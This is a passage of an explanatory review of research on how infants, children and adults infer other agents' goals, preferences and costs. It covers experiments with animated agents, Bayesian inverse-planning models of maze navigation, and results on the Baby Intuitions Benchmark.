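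In a second experiment, 30 viewers saw Tim asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. None of them said that moving was his goal, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself. A third experiment gave Tim a star to carry and put a box with a star on it to his right. When he only hopped towards the box, no one named the movement as his goal. When he hopped towards it and away again, between 33% and 43% of viewers did. Extra trips back and forth made no reliable difference, so repetition alone doesn't explain the answers. Viewers named the movement as the goal when it looked deliberate but was a poor way of achieving anything else.

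Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule. They borrow an example in which a computer prints either even numbers or powers of two. It prints 16 and 64, which both rules allow, but there are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100 and only seven powers of two. If the computer picks at random from that range, the chance of printing 16 and then 64 is 1 in 2,500 under the first rule and 1 in 49 under the second, so the evidence favours powers of two by about 50 to 1.

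"He wants to make some movement or other" is even less specific than "even numbers", since it fits anything Tim might do. A particular routine, such as jump, slide left, jump, slide right, predicts his movements exactly, but it is one of a huge number of possible routines, so its prior probability is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer gives movement goals a total prior probability of 20%, spread evenly over 1,000 routines. Tim's routine then has a prior of 0.02%. If sorting the balls has a prior of 1% and would produce these movements half the time, then after seeing them the observer should consider sorting 25 times as likely as the routine. Without the balls, the observer can rule out sorting, which was the strongest alternative to the routine.

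People usually describe an action on two levels. They treat the movement as a physical means, which could have been different, and the outcome as the purpose. In the empty scene, the observer still talks about goals but changes level, using words that would normally describe the means, "slide left, slide right", to describe the purpose. When Tim is asleep, the observer drops the purpose and says that a machine pushed him. All of these viewers saw the same path, but those who saw a dance expected the steps to continue, while those who saw sorting expected the sorting to continue.

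Infants may do something similar. Schachner and Carey cite an experiment in which an adult made a toy mouse hop across a table, either into a little house or to the same spot with no house there. Infants copied the hopping much more often when there was no house, perhaps because hopping then seemed to be the goal. The infants who watched a circle jump over nothing provide less support for this idea. If they had taken jumping to be its goal, they should have been surprised when it went straight, but they weren't.

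### Looking after the reach and looking ahead

Woodward's result has held up in many variations of the experiment, but not all. In *The pupil collaboration*, Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023) tested 30 nine-month-olds in Canada and France with videos of a hand reaching for a ball or a toy elephant. Woodward had shown only two test events, in which either the toy or the path was new. Sirois and colleagues added events in which both were new or both were familiar. If infants are following the goal of the reach, they should look longer when the hand takes the new toy, whether the path is new or familiar.

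Neither the toy nor the path had a reliable effect on total looking time. Excluding the five infants who had gone through the maximum of 20 habituation trials, average looking times for the four events were all between 5.3 and 5.8 seconds. However, at the start of a test video, the infants tended to look towards the side where the hand had gone during habituation, regardless of which toy was there.

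Sirois and colleagues had also measured the infants' pupils, which widen involuntarily with mental effort and can show when something surprises them. They gave the same recordings to seven teams, each with its own method of analysis. Two teams found no significant effect, and the other five disagreed about which effects were present. The disagreement is a reason for caution about pupil measurements more than about infants. Although the collaboration is described as a multi-lab study, it consists of seven analyses of one dataset, not seven replications.

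This result alone would be a poor reason to abandon Woodward's finding, because the study included only 30 infants, another 32 dropped out or gave unusable data, and the hand started between the toys instead of at one side.

 

The evidence from predictive gaze is harder to dismiss. Looking times measure how long infants look after the hand arrives, but an eye tracker can also record where they look before then. Cannon and Woodward (2012) stopped the hand just short of the toys and found that infants looked ahead to the toy it had usually reached for. Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019) repeated this experiment as part of a study in several laboratories, but their infants seemed to anticipate the hand's usual path instead of its usual toy.

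Infants can look ahead to a goal in simpler circumstances. Ambrosini, Reddy and colleagues (2013), in *Looking Ahead*, found that six-month-olds looked to the object before a whole-hand grasp reached it, and that eight-month-olds also did so for a fingertip grasp. But those infants could watch the hand take shape and move towards its target. In the swap experiment, infants have about a second to predict a path they have never seen. They might recognise a change of goal afterwards without being able to use the goal to make a prediction that fast.

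Sirois and colleagues favour a more sceptical explanation, in which infants learn which events tend to follow which and need no notion of a goal. They cite a computer model by Gumbsch and colleagues (2021) that learns to look ahead to the targets of actions in this way. Such learning could explain why infants look towards the familiar side. It is harder to explain in this way why three-month-olds ignored a hand that repeatedly fell on the same toy, though the explanation could work if they had already learned that falling and reaching hands lead to different things.

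### Goal or preference

If infants do connect the reach with the bear, they may think that the actor was trying to get the bear on those occasions, which is a goal, or that she likes bears better than balls, which is a preference. Only the preference obviously carries over to a new occasion. An infant could therefore understand that every reach was for the bear and still not know what the actor would want after the swap.

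One way to separate the two is to take away the actor's choice. Luo and Johnson (2009) showed six-month-olds an actor who reached for one object without having seen a second one. When she could later see and reach both, the infants did not expect her to keep reaching for the first. This fits the preference reading, because taking the only object you know about doesn't show that you prefer it to another. The result also shows that infants consider what the actor can see, not just what is on the stage.

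Hernik and Southgate (2012) argued from an experiment that nine-month-olds don't need to know an agent's preference to attribute a goal to it. They used a single object, so the agent could not show a preference, and had the agent make detours around obstacles to reach it. The infants treated the agent as pursuing the object. A direct reach for a lone toy takes almost no effort and might happen for many reasons, but repeated detours to the same object are evidence that the agent is after it, even if the agent has never had another to choose from.

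## Barriers of different heights: judging what a goal is worth

Detours take effort, and the effort someone will spend on a thing is a clue to how much they want it. To use this clue, an observer has to see effort as a matter of degree. The film of the jumping circle doesn't show that infants see it this way, because the only alternative to the jump was a straight line. An infant with a simple rule, such as "things go straight when nothing is in the way", would also have looked longer at the jump.

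In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) made both test paths curved. Twenty six-month-olds watched a red ball with a smiling face set off towards a blue cone. A barrier dropped in its way, and the ball backed up and jumped over it, jumping higher when the barrier was taller. In the test films, the barrier was much lower than any the infants had seen. The ball either made a new, low jump to suit it or repeated the jump it had used for the tallest barrier. Infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.4.

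Another 20 infants saw the same jumps with the barriers beyond the cone, where they blocked nothing, and showed no reliable preference, so a liking for high or fast jumps can't explain the first result. The last 20 infants were in the experiment that Wik's thesis describes, in which the pointless jumps came before the low barrier. They too looked longer at the high jump, for 12.5 seconds against 10.2.

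Liu and Spelke conclude that infants expect agents to keep costs as low as possible, even when every available path has some cost. They acknowledge that infants may not have understood this cost as effort, because the high jump was also the longer and less direct path. Infants may have compared only the length or directness of the paths.

### Reward minus cost

An observer who can rank costs can also weigh them against what the agent gains. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people do this from early childhood. In their theory, people assume that others choose whatever brings them the most utility, where utility is reward minus cost:

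U = R − C

In the simplest version, the reward R comes from the outcome and the cost C from the actions that lead to it. The agent picks the plan with the highest utility, and does nothing if no plan has a utility above zero. The theory describes what observers assume, so it can be right even if the people they watch don't choose this way. Economists once used much the same mathematics to describe real choices, and it fails in many economic settings. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare the observers' assumption to intuitive physics, which is too simple but works well enough in everyday life.

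The principle of efficient action follows from this theory. Once the goal is fixed, every route brings the same reward, so the route that takes the least effort gives the agent the most utility. The theory also makes a claim about which goals an agent will pursue. This allows an observer to infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it puts into reaching it, which is a form of inverse planning.

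Suppose an agent spends 5 units of effort to reach a triangle but refuses to spend 5 units to reach a square. The triangle must be worth more than 5 to the agent (R(triangle) − 5 > 0), and the square less than 5 (R(square) − 5 < 0). An observer can therefore infer that the agent values the triangle more, without knowing either value. If the two shapes are later equally far away, reaching either takes the same effort, so the agent should go to the triangle.

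The observer has learned the order of the rewards but not the size of the gap. Values of 5.1 and 4.9 would lead to the same two choices as values of 100 and 0. Further choices narrow the range. If the agent also goes to the square when the cost is 2, but not to the triangle when the cost is 8, the square is worth between 2 and 5 and the triangle between 5 and 8. The observer can now predict some choices in which the costs differ. If the triangle costs 7 and the square costs 1, going to the triangle has a utility below 1 and going to the square has one above 1, so the agent should take the square even though it likes the triangle better.

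Refusals are important to this reasoning. If the observer had seen only that the agent spent an effort of 5 to reach the triangle and 2 to reach the square, the square might still be worth 10 and just have been easier to reach. In general, making a large effort is good evidence of a high reward, and refusing to make a small effort is good evidence of a low one. Making a small effort or refusing a large one is much weaker evidence, because a wide range of rewards would lead to the same choice.

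Agents also make mistakes, so Jara-Ettinger and colleagues make the probability of a plan proportional to exp(U/κ), where U is the plan's utility and a larger κ means a noisier agent. If κ is 1 and doing nothing has a utility of 0, an agent that values the triangle at 6 will make a trip whose effort subtracts 5 from its utility about 73% of the time. An agent that values it at 4 will make the same trip about 27% of the time. Seeing the trip once therefore favours the higher value by less than three to one. If κ is 0.2, it favours the higher value by almost 150 to one. How much an observer can learn from one choice depends heavily on how reliable they take the agent to be.

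### Barriers, ramps and gaps

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants draw this kind of conclusion. They showed 80 ten-month-olds animations of a round character and two others, here called the triangle and the square. In the first experiment, one of these two would jump and make a noise, the round character would start towards it, and a barrier would fall between them. The round character looked up at the barrier and then either jumped over it or turned back. It jumped a low barrier but not a medium one to reach the square, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach the triangle.

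In the test films, the round character stood between the other two on level ground and went to one of them. It had visited and refused each of them equally often, and all the jumps had taken the same time, so infants couldn't identify its favourite from the number of visits or the time spent on each. Infants still looked longer when it chose the square, which is consistent with their expecting it to prefer the triangle.

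Higher jumps are also longer and faster, so in a second experiment the researchers replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness. In a third, they used gaps in the ground, so the character didn't have to go higher to reach the triangle. The table gives the average looking times.

| Obstacle | Infants | Character chose the square (less effort before) | Character chose the triangle (more effort before) |
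|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

Each result alone is only modestly convincing, with two-tailed p-values between 0.019 and 0.036. But all three effects are in the same direction, Liu and colleagues predicted the direction of the last two in advance, and chance is a poor explanation for the combined result (p < 0.001). They argue that no single visible feature, such as height or path length, can explain all three results, and that infants must be responding to something more abstract, such as effort.

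In the experiment with gaps, infants may instead have judged a wide gap by the danger of falling into it, because they had first seen a ball roll over the edge of each gap and shatter. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question whether infants treat risk or mental effort as a cost. Liu et al. (2022) later reported that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

Infants may also have used a shortcut, ignoring the refusals and assuming that agents like whatever they work hardest for. This would lead to the same prediction as the reasoning in the worked example, which depends on the medium barrier that the character jumped for the triangle and refused for the square. Liu and colleagues compared several computer models and found that only one with both costs and rewards could account for their results together with earlier ones, including Woodward's and the jumping circle.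 This is evidence against any single shortcut explaining all the results, but infants could still use different shortcuts in different situations.

Older children clearly do more. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which five-year-olds met two puppets, one that liked crackers more than cookies and one that liked both equally. With the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one, both puppets took cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children chose the one that preferred crackers. Neither puppet had tried to climb, so the children had to infer which one couldn't from what each preferred. Two-year-olds also consider difficulty when judging character. After seeing two puppets refuse to help someone start a toy, they judged the puppet that had found the toy hard to operate to be nicer than the one that had found it easy.

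### Choices that infants don't predict

Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the 2017 study, told MIT News that the mathematics behind economists' idea of rational choice is in some sense "very intuitive to babies who don't know math". If so, infants should also be able to reason in the other direction. When they can see that one option has a higher reward or takes less effort, they should expect the agent to choose it.

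*Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues, 2020) found no good evidence that 10-month-olds expect others to choose the better option. In the first experiment, 24 infants watched a character repeatedly choose one kind of fruit over another, for instance a banana over a strawberry. The character then chose between one banana and three. Infants looked for 19.3 seconds when it chose three and 15.0 seconds when it chose one. If they had expected it to want more, they should have looked longer when it chose one. Infants of this age crawl towards the larger number of crackers when choosing for themselves, but they may not assume that others also want more of a good thing. Alternatively, the three bananas may have caught their attention because they were new.

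The researchers then kept the reward the same and varied the effort needed to reach it. One banana lay behind a low wall and an identical one behind a high wall, and the character jumped over one of the walls to get the banana behind it. Twenty-four infants looked slightly longer at the high jump, but the difference was not reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment without sound effects, another 24 infants looked slightly longer at the low jump, but that difference was not reliable either.

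These infants were older than those who expected the red ball to make the lowest jump it could. The results may differ because the red ball had only one cone to reach, while the character had two bananas to choose between. Schlingloff and colleagues suggest that infants can compare different ways of reaching one goal before they can compare goals. They add that infants may have assumed the banana behind the high wall was better, which would fit the theory. The 2017 result depends on infants making this kind of inference when an agent works harder for one target. But the inference also makes the theory hard to test, since an observer can make almost any effortful choice look sensible by assuming a larger reward. Dennett's chess player can make a similar adjustment when a prediction fails.

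Somewhat older infants give more support to the theory. In *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months. The infants watched a film in which two identical balls lay behind open doorways, one nearer than the other. A character started moving, and the film froze before it was clear where the character was going. Infants spent 61% of their ball-looking time on the nearer ball, which is reliably above chance. When the balls were absent, they spent 54% of their doorway-looking time on the nearer doorway, which is not reliably different from chance.

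However, comparing the two conditions directly gave no evidence of a difference, so the presence of the balls may not have mattered. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues also point out that infants may have looked for any possible goal near the character and stopped at the first one they found. An experiment in which the nearest ball is the harder one to reach would separate these explanations. Scott and Baillargeon (2013) provide independent support, having found that 16-month-olds looked longer when a person chose the one of two identical objects that took more steps to get.

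### Making things easier for someone else

The theory can also describe helping. A helper gains a reward by increasing someone else's utility, for instance by clearing a path so that the other person can get somewhere with less effort. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues noted that infants prefer characters who help others, and considered this consistent with their theory. But infants might like helpers without understanding that help saves effort. In most of the films shown to infants, the helper partly copies the other character's actions, so some psychologists think infants may see the helper as an imitator.

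Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility*, tested whether 12-month-olds have this understanding. Infants saw a yellow circle that wanted a strawberry on the other side of a wall. Alone, the circle had to go the long way round, but when a green square was present, the square cleared a gap in the wall and the circle took the short way through. The study tested whether infants would then expect the square to do whatever made the circle's trip easier.

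The infants showed no sign of it. In one experiment, 24 infants looked about equally long whether the square opened a door that gave the circle a short path or one that gave it a longer path. In another, 24 other infants looked for 16.4 seconds when the square removed the obstacle in the circle's way and 15.9 seconds when it removed one that wasn't blocking anything.

In a control experiment, the square always cleared the direct path, and the circle either took it or made a needless detour. Twenty-four infants looked at the detour for 17.3 seconds and the direct route for 10.0, so the films were clear enough for infants to see what the circle was after and to expect it to get there efficiently. But in the earlier results, infants didn't seem to treat the circle's costs as something the square cared about. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues draw this conclusion only tentatively and call the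 infant results somewhat inconclusive.

They then tested 64 three-year-olds. When children watched two characters move rocks and had to say which one had helped, they picked the one who had shortened the path in 61% and 64% of their answers, a little better than chance. When they had to help by moving one of two rocks themselves, they freed the shorter path no more often than chance. Moving either rock would have let the character reach an apple, though, so the children may reasonably have thought that both choices helped.

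### Whose effort is it?

In the worked example, the observer knew that each trip took 5 units of effort. In practice, an observer sees a wall and a jump and has to estimate the effort. Suppose the observer estimates 5 for both trips, but the agent has a weakness that makes the trip to the square take 9. The agent's refusal to make that trip then shows only that it values the square at less than 9. It might value the square at 8 and the triangle at 6, the reverse of the observer's ranking, and still behave in exactly the same way.

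Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that costs differ from one agent to another and that observers often have to infer them. They also warn that people may assume others' costs are like their own. An observer who does this can conclude that someone didn't care enough to make a small effort to help, when helping would have been hard for that person. An observer can even be wrong about whether an action is a cost. People treat actions as costs and outcomes as rewards by default, but for someone who dances for fun, the dancing is itself the reward.

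The infant experiments always measured effort by something like the height of a wall, the steepness of a ramp or the length of a path. These measures suit a body that has weight and must move through space. We can't use them to judge how much a square on the board is worth to Dennett's chess computer, because moving a queen across the board takes the program no more effort than pushing a pawn forward.

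## Agents in a maze: goal inference as Bayesian inverse planning

Effort is easier to measure in a maze because it depends mostly on how far the agent has to walk. In 2009, Baker and colleagues used simple mazes to test whether an explicit calculation could reproduce adults' judgments about where someone is heading. They started from Gergely and Csibra's account of how infants interpret actions, in which an action depends only on a goal and the visible constraints. The 2009 calculation leaves out beliefs, so it assumes the agent can see the whole maze.

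Baker and colleagues compare goal inference to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into a flat image, and a viewer has to work backwards from the image to the scene. Similarly, planning turns a goal into movements, and an observer has to work backwards from the movements to the goal. Many goals could produce the same movements, just as many scenes could produce the same image, so the observer needs some prior idea of which goals are likely.

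### A maze as a series of choices

The maze is a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, with a wall and three possible goals labelled A, B and C. Baker and colleagues describe it as a *Markov decision problem*, a standard way to set out a task that requires a series of choices. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the effect of each action, and the penalty for taking it.

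Here the state consists of the positions of the agent, the walls and the goals, and only the agent moves. It can stay where it is or step to any of the eight neighbouring squares that a wall doesn't block. A step north, south, east or west costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2 because it is longer. Standing still also costs 1, which gives the agent a reason to keep going. The costs stop once it reaches its goal. Golf can be described in the same way, where the state includes the ball's position and each stroke costs 1, except that a shot doesn't always land where the player intended.

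To choose well, the agent has to consider the rest of the trip as well as the next step. Let V(s) be the expected cost of getting from square s to the goal, written as a negative number, so that V is zero at the goal and lower further away. If action a takes the agent from square s to square s′, the value of that action is

Q(s, a) = −cost(a) + V(s′)

A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest Q. To allow for hesitation and wrong turns, Baker and colleagues instead give every action some probability:

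P(a | s, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the result for each action by the sum of the results for all available actions gives that action's probability. This is the softmax rule, which the naive utility calculus also uses, with 1/κ where this model has β. The determinism parameter β sets how reliably the agent takes the most efficient action. When β is 0, the agent moves at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to a perfect planner.

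Suppose the agent stands three squares west of its goal in an open room. The whole trip costs 3 if it first steps east, about 3.83 if it first steps north-east, and 4 if it first stands still for a turn. If we ignore mistakes later in the trip, an agent with a β of 2 steps east about 60% of the time. With a β of 0.5, it does so only about 21% of the time, compared with 11% for an agent that moves at random.

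The full calculation includes later mistakes. An agent that sometimes takes wrong turns should expect a longer trip, so V depends on the probabilities of the actions, which in turn depend on V. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier version of this work, computes V by a standard method called value iteration. The method starts with a guess for every square, recalculates each value from those of the neighbouring squares, and repeats this until the values settle.

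### From a route back to a goal

So far the calculation runs from goals to actions. An observer sees the actions and wants the goal. For each possible goal, the model gives the probability of every step the agent took, and multiplying these gives the likelihood of the whole path. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior:

P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

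Suppose that a wall with a gap in it stands between an agent and two goals, and that the routes have these invented costs:

| Goal | Through the gap | Round the wall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.5 |
| B | 8 | 10 |

The agent goes round the wall. Baker and colleagues apply the softmax rule at every step, but the logic is easier to follow if we apply it once, to whole routes. With a β of 2, an agent heading for A goes round with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.5)), or about 0.73. Going round takes an agent heading for B 2 extra units, so it does this with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2 × 2)), or about 0.018. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.018), or about 0.98.

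As in the naive utility calculus, a less reliable agent's actions are weaker evidence of its goal. With a β of 0.5, the probability of going round is about 0.56 if the goal is A and 0.27 if it is B, so the posterior for A is only about 0.68.

If the wall has no gap, the agent has to go round it whichever goal it is heading for. The route then has a likelihood of 1 under both goals, so the posterior stays at 0.5. Going round the wall is evidence for A only if the agent could have gone through a gap instead.

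Going through the gap would be less decisive. With a β of 2, it would raise the probability of B to only about 0.79, because an agent heading for A loses just half a unit by taking the gap and could easily make that mistake.

### Changing one's mind or running an errand

The example assumes that the agent has one goal and keeps it. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down the street, then suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic path to a single destination, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and started rushing to her next errand. They built a version of the model for each explanation.

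The fixed-goal version can account for a detour only as noise, by using a low β. In the changing-goal version, the agent may switch goals after any step, with a fixed probability γ. In the subgoal version, the agent may intend to pass through one particular square on the way to its final goal.

Baker and colleagues compared these versions with a simple heuristic that uses only the agent's last step and selects the goal that best fits it. Others had proposed similar heuristics to explain how people recognise intentional movement.

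To see how they differ, suppose that the agent in the worked example goes round the wall and then takes a step that is ten times as likely if it is heading for B as if it is heading for A. Before this step, the observer gave A a probability of 0.98. If the goal is fixed, the step lowers that only to about 0.80. If there was a 25% chance that the agent changed its goal after passing the wall, B's probability rises to about 0.78. The last-step heuristic leaves out the trip round the wall, so B's probability is about 0.91.

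### Judging where the alien is going

In the first experiment, 16 members of the MIT subject pool watched 99 short animations of a small circle moving through a maze. The wall was either solid or had a gap, and the location of goal C varied. Each animation paused before the circle reached a goal. Participants chose the likeliest goal and rated how likely the others were relative to it. The researchers scaled each person's ratings to add up to 1, then averaged them across participants.

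As in the worked example, a gap in the wall changed which goal people thought likely. When the circle went round a solid wall, they gave A and B similar probabilities until it had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap but the circle still went round, they considered B less likely while it was on its way. When the circle went through the gap, they rated B the most likely goal and A about half as likely.

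The table gives the average correlation between each version's predictions and people's judgments in all three experiments.

| Version | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1, the changing-goal version did best, scoring 0.97 to the heuristic's 0.96. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.032), and the researchers used cross-validation so that the extra parameter would not give the changing-goal version an unfair advantage. But such a small difference would be weak evidence that people weigh up the whole path. The two make similar predictions in most of the animations, because an agent on the shortest path to one goal keeps moving towards it.

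The better evidence comes from paths on which their predictions differ. Baker and colleagues separately analysed the tenth and eleventh steps in the mazes with a gap, after the circle had passed the wall. At the tenth step, the circle's latest movement fitted A and B equally well, but its earlier choice of route favoured one of them. In one maze where the circle had gone round the wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-step heuristic predicted almost equal ratings.

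At the eleventh step, the circle sometimes turned clearly towards B, and people quickly switched to B, as both the heuristic and the changing-goal version predicted. The subgoal version predicted the switch only weakly, and the fixed-goal version still gave A the higher probability. Only the changing-goal version matched people's judgments at both steps. All of the heuristic's large errors, and most of those made by the fixed-goal and subgoal versions, came from these trials.

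People therefore seem to remember the earlier part of a path but give it less weight when newer evidence contradicts it. The comparison with the heuristic doesn't settle whether they think about planning at all. To make the heuristic comparable with their own models, Baker and colleagues formulated it as a special case of the changing-goal version in which the goal can change arbitrarily after every step. It therefore still takes routes around walls into account when matching the last step to a goal. They did not test a cruder shortcut that ignores walls and picks the letter the circle is heading toward. The effect of the gap is stronger evidence for planning, because people changed their judgments when the only difference was a route the circle hadn't taken.

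The changing-goal model fits people's judgments well across a range of parameter values. In the 2007 paper, which seems to report the same first two experiments, Baker and colleagues tried six values of β from 0.25 to 4 with four different probabilities of changing goals. In the first experiment, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.91 or above for all 24 combinations, while the fixed-goal version never got above 0.83.

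### Looking back and predicting the next route

In the second experiment, 16 other people judged goals in hindsight. They watched one of 95 animations to the end. The researchers then marked an earlier point on the path and asked which goal the circle "had in mind" there. The changing-goal version infers the goal at that point from the evidence both before and after it.

The fixed-goal and subgoal versions scored only 0.57 and 0.58. They allow only one final goal for the whole path, so they must give the same answer wherever the researchers put the mark, but people's answers varied with its position. The question may have encouraged this variation, because asking what the circle had in mind at one moment suggests that it may have had something else in mind later. Baker and colleagues accept that the task may have made people more ready to infer changes of goal. The low scores show that people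 can think of a goal as changing, but are weaker evidence of how often they would do so without prompting.

The changing-goal version again did better than the heuristic (0.95 against 0.91), but this time it fitted best with a high probability of changing goals and a β of 0.5 instead of 2, which brings it closer to the heuristic. Participants were told that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, and this may have led people to expect noisier movement.

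The third experiment was a harder test because participants had to make a prediction. Twenty-three people watched a circle travel to a small orange triangle, the only marked goal. They then saw two routes the circle might take from a new starting point. One went directly to the triangle, and the other passed through a particular unmarked square on the way. Participants rated which route was more likely, and rated the routes again after each of three more trips.

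In some mazes, every trip went through that square only because it was on the shortest way past the wall. People then expected the circle to take the direct route from the new starting point. In other mazes, the circle detoured through the square when it didn't have to. People came to expect it to go there again, more strongly after larger detours and after each further trip.

The subgoal version's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with these ratings. The fixed-goal version always predicted the direct route, so it could not explain why people's expectations changed. The changing-goal version and the heuristic needed an extension to make predictions here, and even then their correlation was only 0.54. They treated each detour as a temporary change of goal, so they predicted more arbitrary changes on the next trip instead of a return to the same square.

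A long enough list of subgoals can explain any path exactly, so an observer who infers subgoals needs a way to avoid finding them everywhere. A Bayesian observer does this by giving each particular subgoal a low prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain trip to the triangle starts out 100 times as likely as a trip through one particular square, and that each detour through the square is ten times as likely if the circle means to go there. After one detour, the plain trip is still ten times as likely as the subgoal. After two they are equally likely, and after three the subgoal is ten times as likely. If a wall forces the circle through the square, the path is about equally likely with or without the subgoal, so the plain trip remains the likelier explanation however many trips the observer sees.

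Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had found the same gradual shift in a smaller 2005 study, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. Sixteen people watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from four starting points, knowing that it had learned to take a fairly direct path. When the mouse kept running to one spot in the middle of the box first, people became more confident after every run that it would do so again. In a comparison condition, the first run was identical but the later runs were direct, and people kept expecting the direct path.

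### What the instructions had already settled

Before the first experiment, the researchers told participants that they would see members of an intelligent alien species, each moving towards a goal. The possible goals were three letters shown on the screen, and participants only had to decide which one the alien was heading for.

They could not answer that the circle was drifting, or that it was following a fixed rule such as "stay next to the wall" (the device hypothesis), so they did not have to decide whether to describe it in terms of a goal. The model's list of explanations also contains only goals. A correlation of 0.97 is therefore strong evidence about how people choose between goals once they have taken the intentional stance, but it does not show when they take it.

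Baker and colleagues recognise this. In 2009 they were still developing a model in which the observer would first compare three kinds of explanation for a movement: an intentional agent, a living thing without intentions, and an inanimate object. The observer would judge each kind by how well its more specific hypotheses explain the movement. There were no experimental results for this model yet.

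They did try a similar idea on their three existing experiments, to explain why the changing-goal version best matched people's judgments in two of them and the subgoal version in the other. For each experiment, they calculated how probable the animations were under each version. The version that matched people best was also the one that made the animations most probable. Perhaps people choose the kind of goal, as well as the particular goal, that best explains what they see. But three experiments are limited evidence, and the two measures agreed only on which version was best. In the first experiment, the heuristic matched people almost perfectly but made the animations least probable.

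The model also doesn't show how people arrive at their answers. They might use a theory of how agents behave, or they might imagine themselves in the maze and ask where they would be going. Baker and colleagues say that inverse planning fits both accounts, and suggest measuring how observers plan and checking whether this predicts how they infer other people's goals.

Averaging also hides how individuals judge. If two-thirds of participants were certain of A and the rest were certain of B, their average would match the judgment of one careful observer who gave A a probability of 0.67. The model closely fits the group's average, but each person may be using a much simpler method.

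Finally, the researchers estimated β from the same judgments they wanted to explain. The best value for the winning version was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The differences have plausible explanations, such as the less noisy paths in the third experiment, but the researchers didn't independently measure how reliable people thought the aliens were.

### The model and the jumping circle

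In the 2005 paper, Baker and colleagues ran the model on a simplified version of the jumping-circle film, which infants had watched without a cover story about aliens. Given paths that curved around an obstacle, the model assigned a much higher probability to the straight path than to the old curved one once the obstacle was removed. This matches the infants' surprise at the unnecessary jump. Given the same curved paths with no obstacle, the model assigned about equal probability to both test paths, which matches the control group's lack of preference.

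Gergely and colleagues had suggested that the control infants saw no purpose in the jump. Under the model, the infants could instead have attributed a goal to the circle and still shown no preference between the paths. If the circle may want to reach its target by way of a particular point, the curved path becomes more probable, just enough to cancel the advantage of the straight one.

This is harder to reconcile with Liu and Spelke's low-barrier result. Infants who had watched pointless high jumps looked longer at another high jump, which should have remained plausible to them if they thought the agent wanted to pass through a high point.

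*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned many infant experiments into one set of tasks for computer models. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. In each episode, the model receives eight films that introduce an agent, then a test film in which the agent does something expected or unexpected. A model gets a pair of episodes right if it gives the unexpected ending a higher surprise score than the expected one, so guessing would score 50%.

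The tasks cover several findings from the infant studies. In one, two objects swap places, as in Woodward's experiment, and the model should predict that the agent will still go to its preferred object. In another, a new agent appears, and the model should treat its preferences as unknown. Other tasks put the preferred object out of reach or remove a barrier that the agent had to open with a key. The last group tests whether the model predicts that an agent will take an efficient path, and whether it stops predicting this for an agent that has been making pointless detours.

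Gandhi and colleagues first tested neural networks, which learned from thousands of training episodes to predict the next video frame or the agent's next action. The networks had little trouble finding short paths, but mostly ignored what the first eight films showed about the individual agent. Two tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object. A third learned where the agent went instead of which object it went to, and scored well below chance when the objects swapped places.

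In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) applied inverse planning to the same tasks. They kept the maze model's step costs and softmax rule, but had the observer learn which objects each agent prefers and how large its β is.

The model starts by treating every possible set of preferences between two objects as equally likely. If the agent clearly goes to the blue object all eight times, the probability that it will choose blue next is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%. For a new agent, that probability is 50% again. If the blue object is out of reach, the model removes it from the agent's options, so going to the red one is unsurprising.

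An observer who learns β can explain the pointless detours. An agent that keeps taking roundabout routes probably has a low β, so another roundabout route is only mildly surprising. This gives another explanation for the control group's behavior in the jumping-circle experiment. The infants may have decided that the circle is unreliable rather than that it wants to pass through a particular point.

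Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured surprise by how much the test film changed the estimates of the agent's goal and of its β, and by how improbable the agent's least expected movement was. A large value on any one of these measures makes a film implausible. The table compares their model's percentage of correct judgments with those of Gandhi and colleagues' three networks.

| Task | Inverse planning | Neural networks |
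|---|---|---|
| Preferred object changes place | 99.7 | 26.3 to 48.3 |
| New agent appears | 99.2 | 48.2 to 50.3 |
| Preferred object is out of reach | 99.7 | 74.0 to 81.6 |
| Key is no longer needed | 98.5 | 67.0 to 79.9 |
| Old path is no longer efficient | 94.9 | 92.8 to 99.2 |
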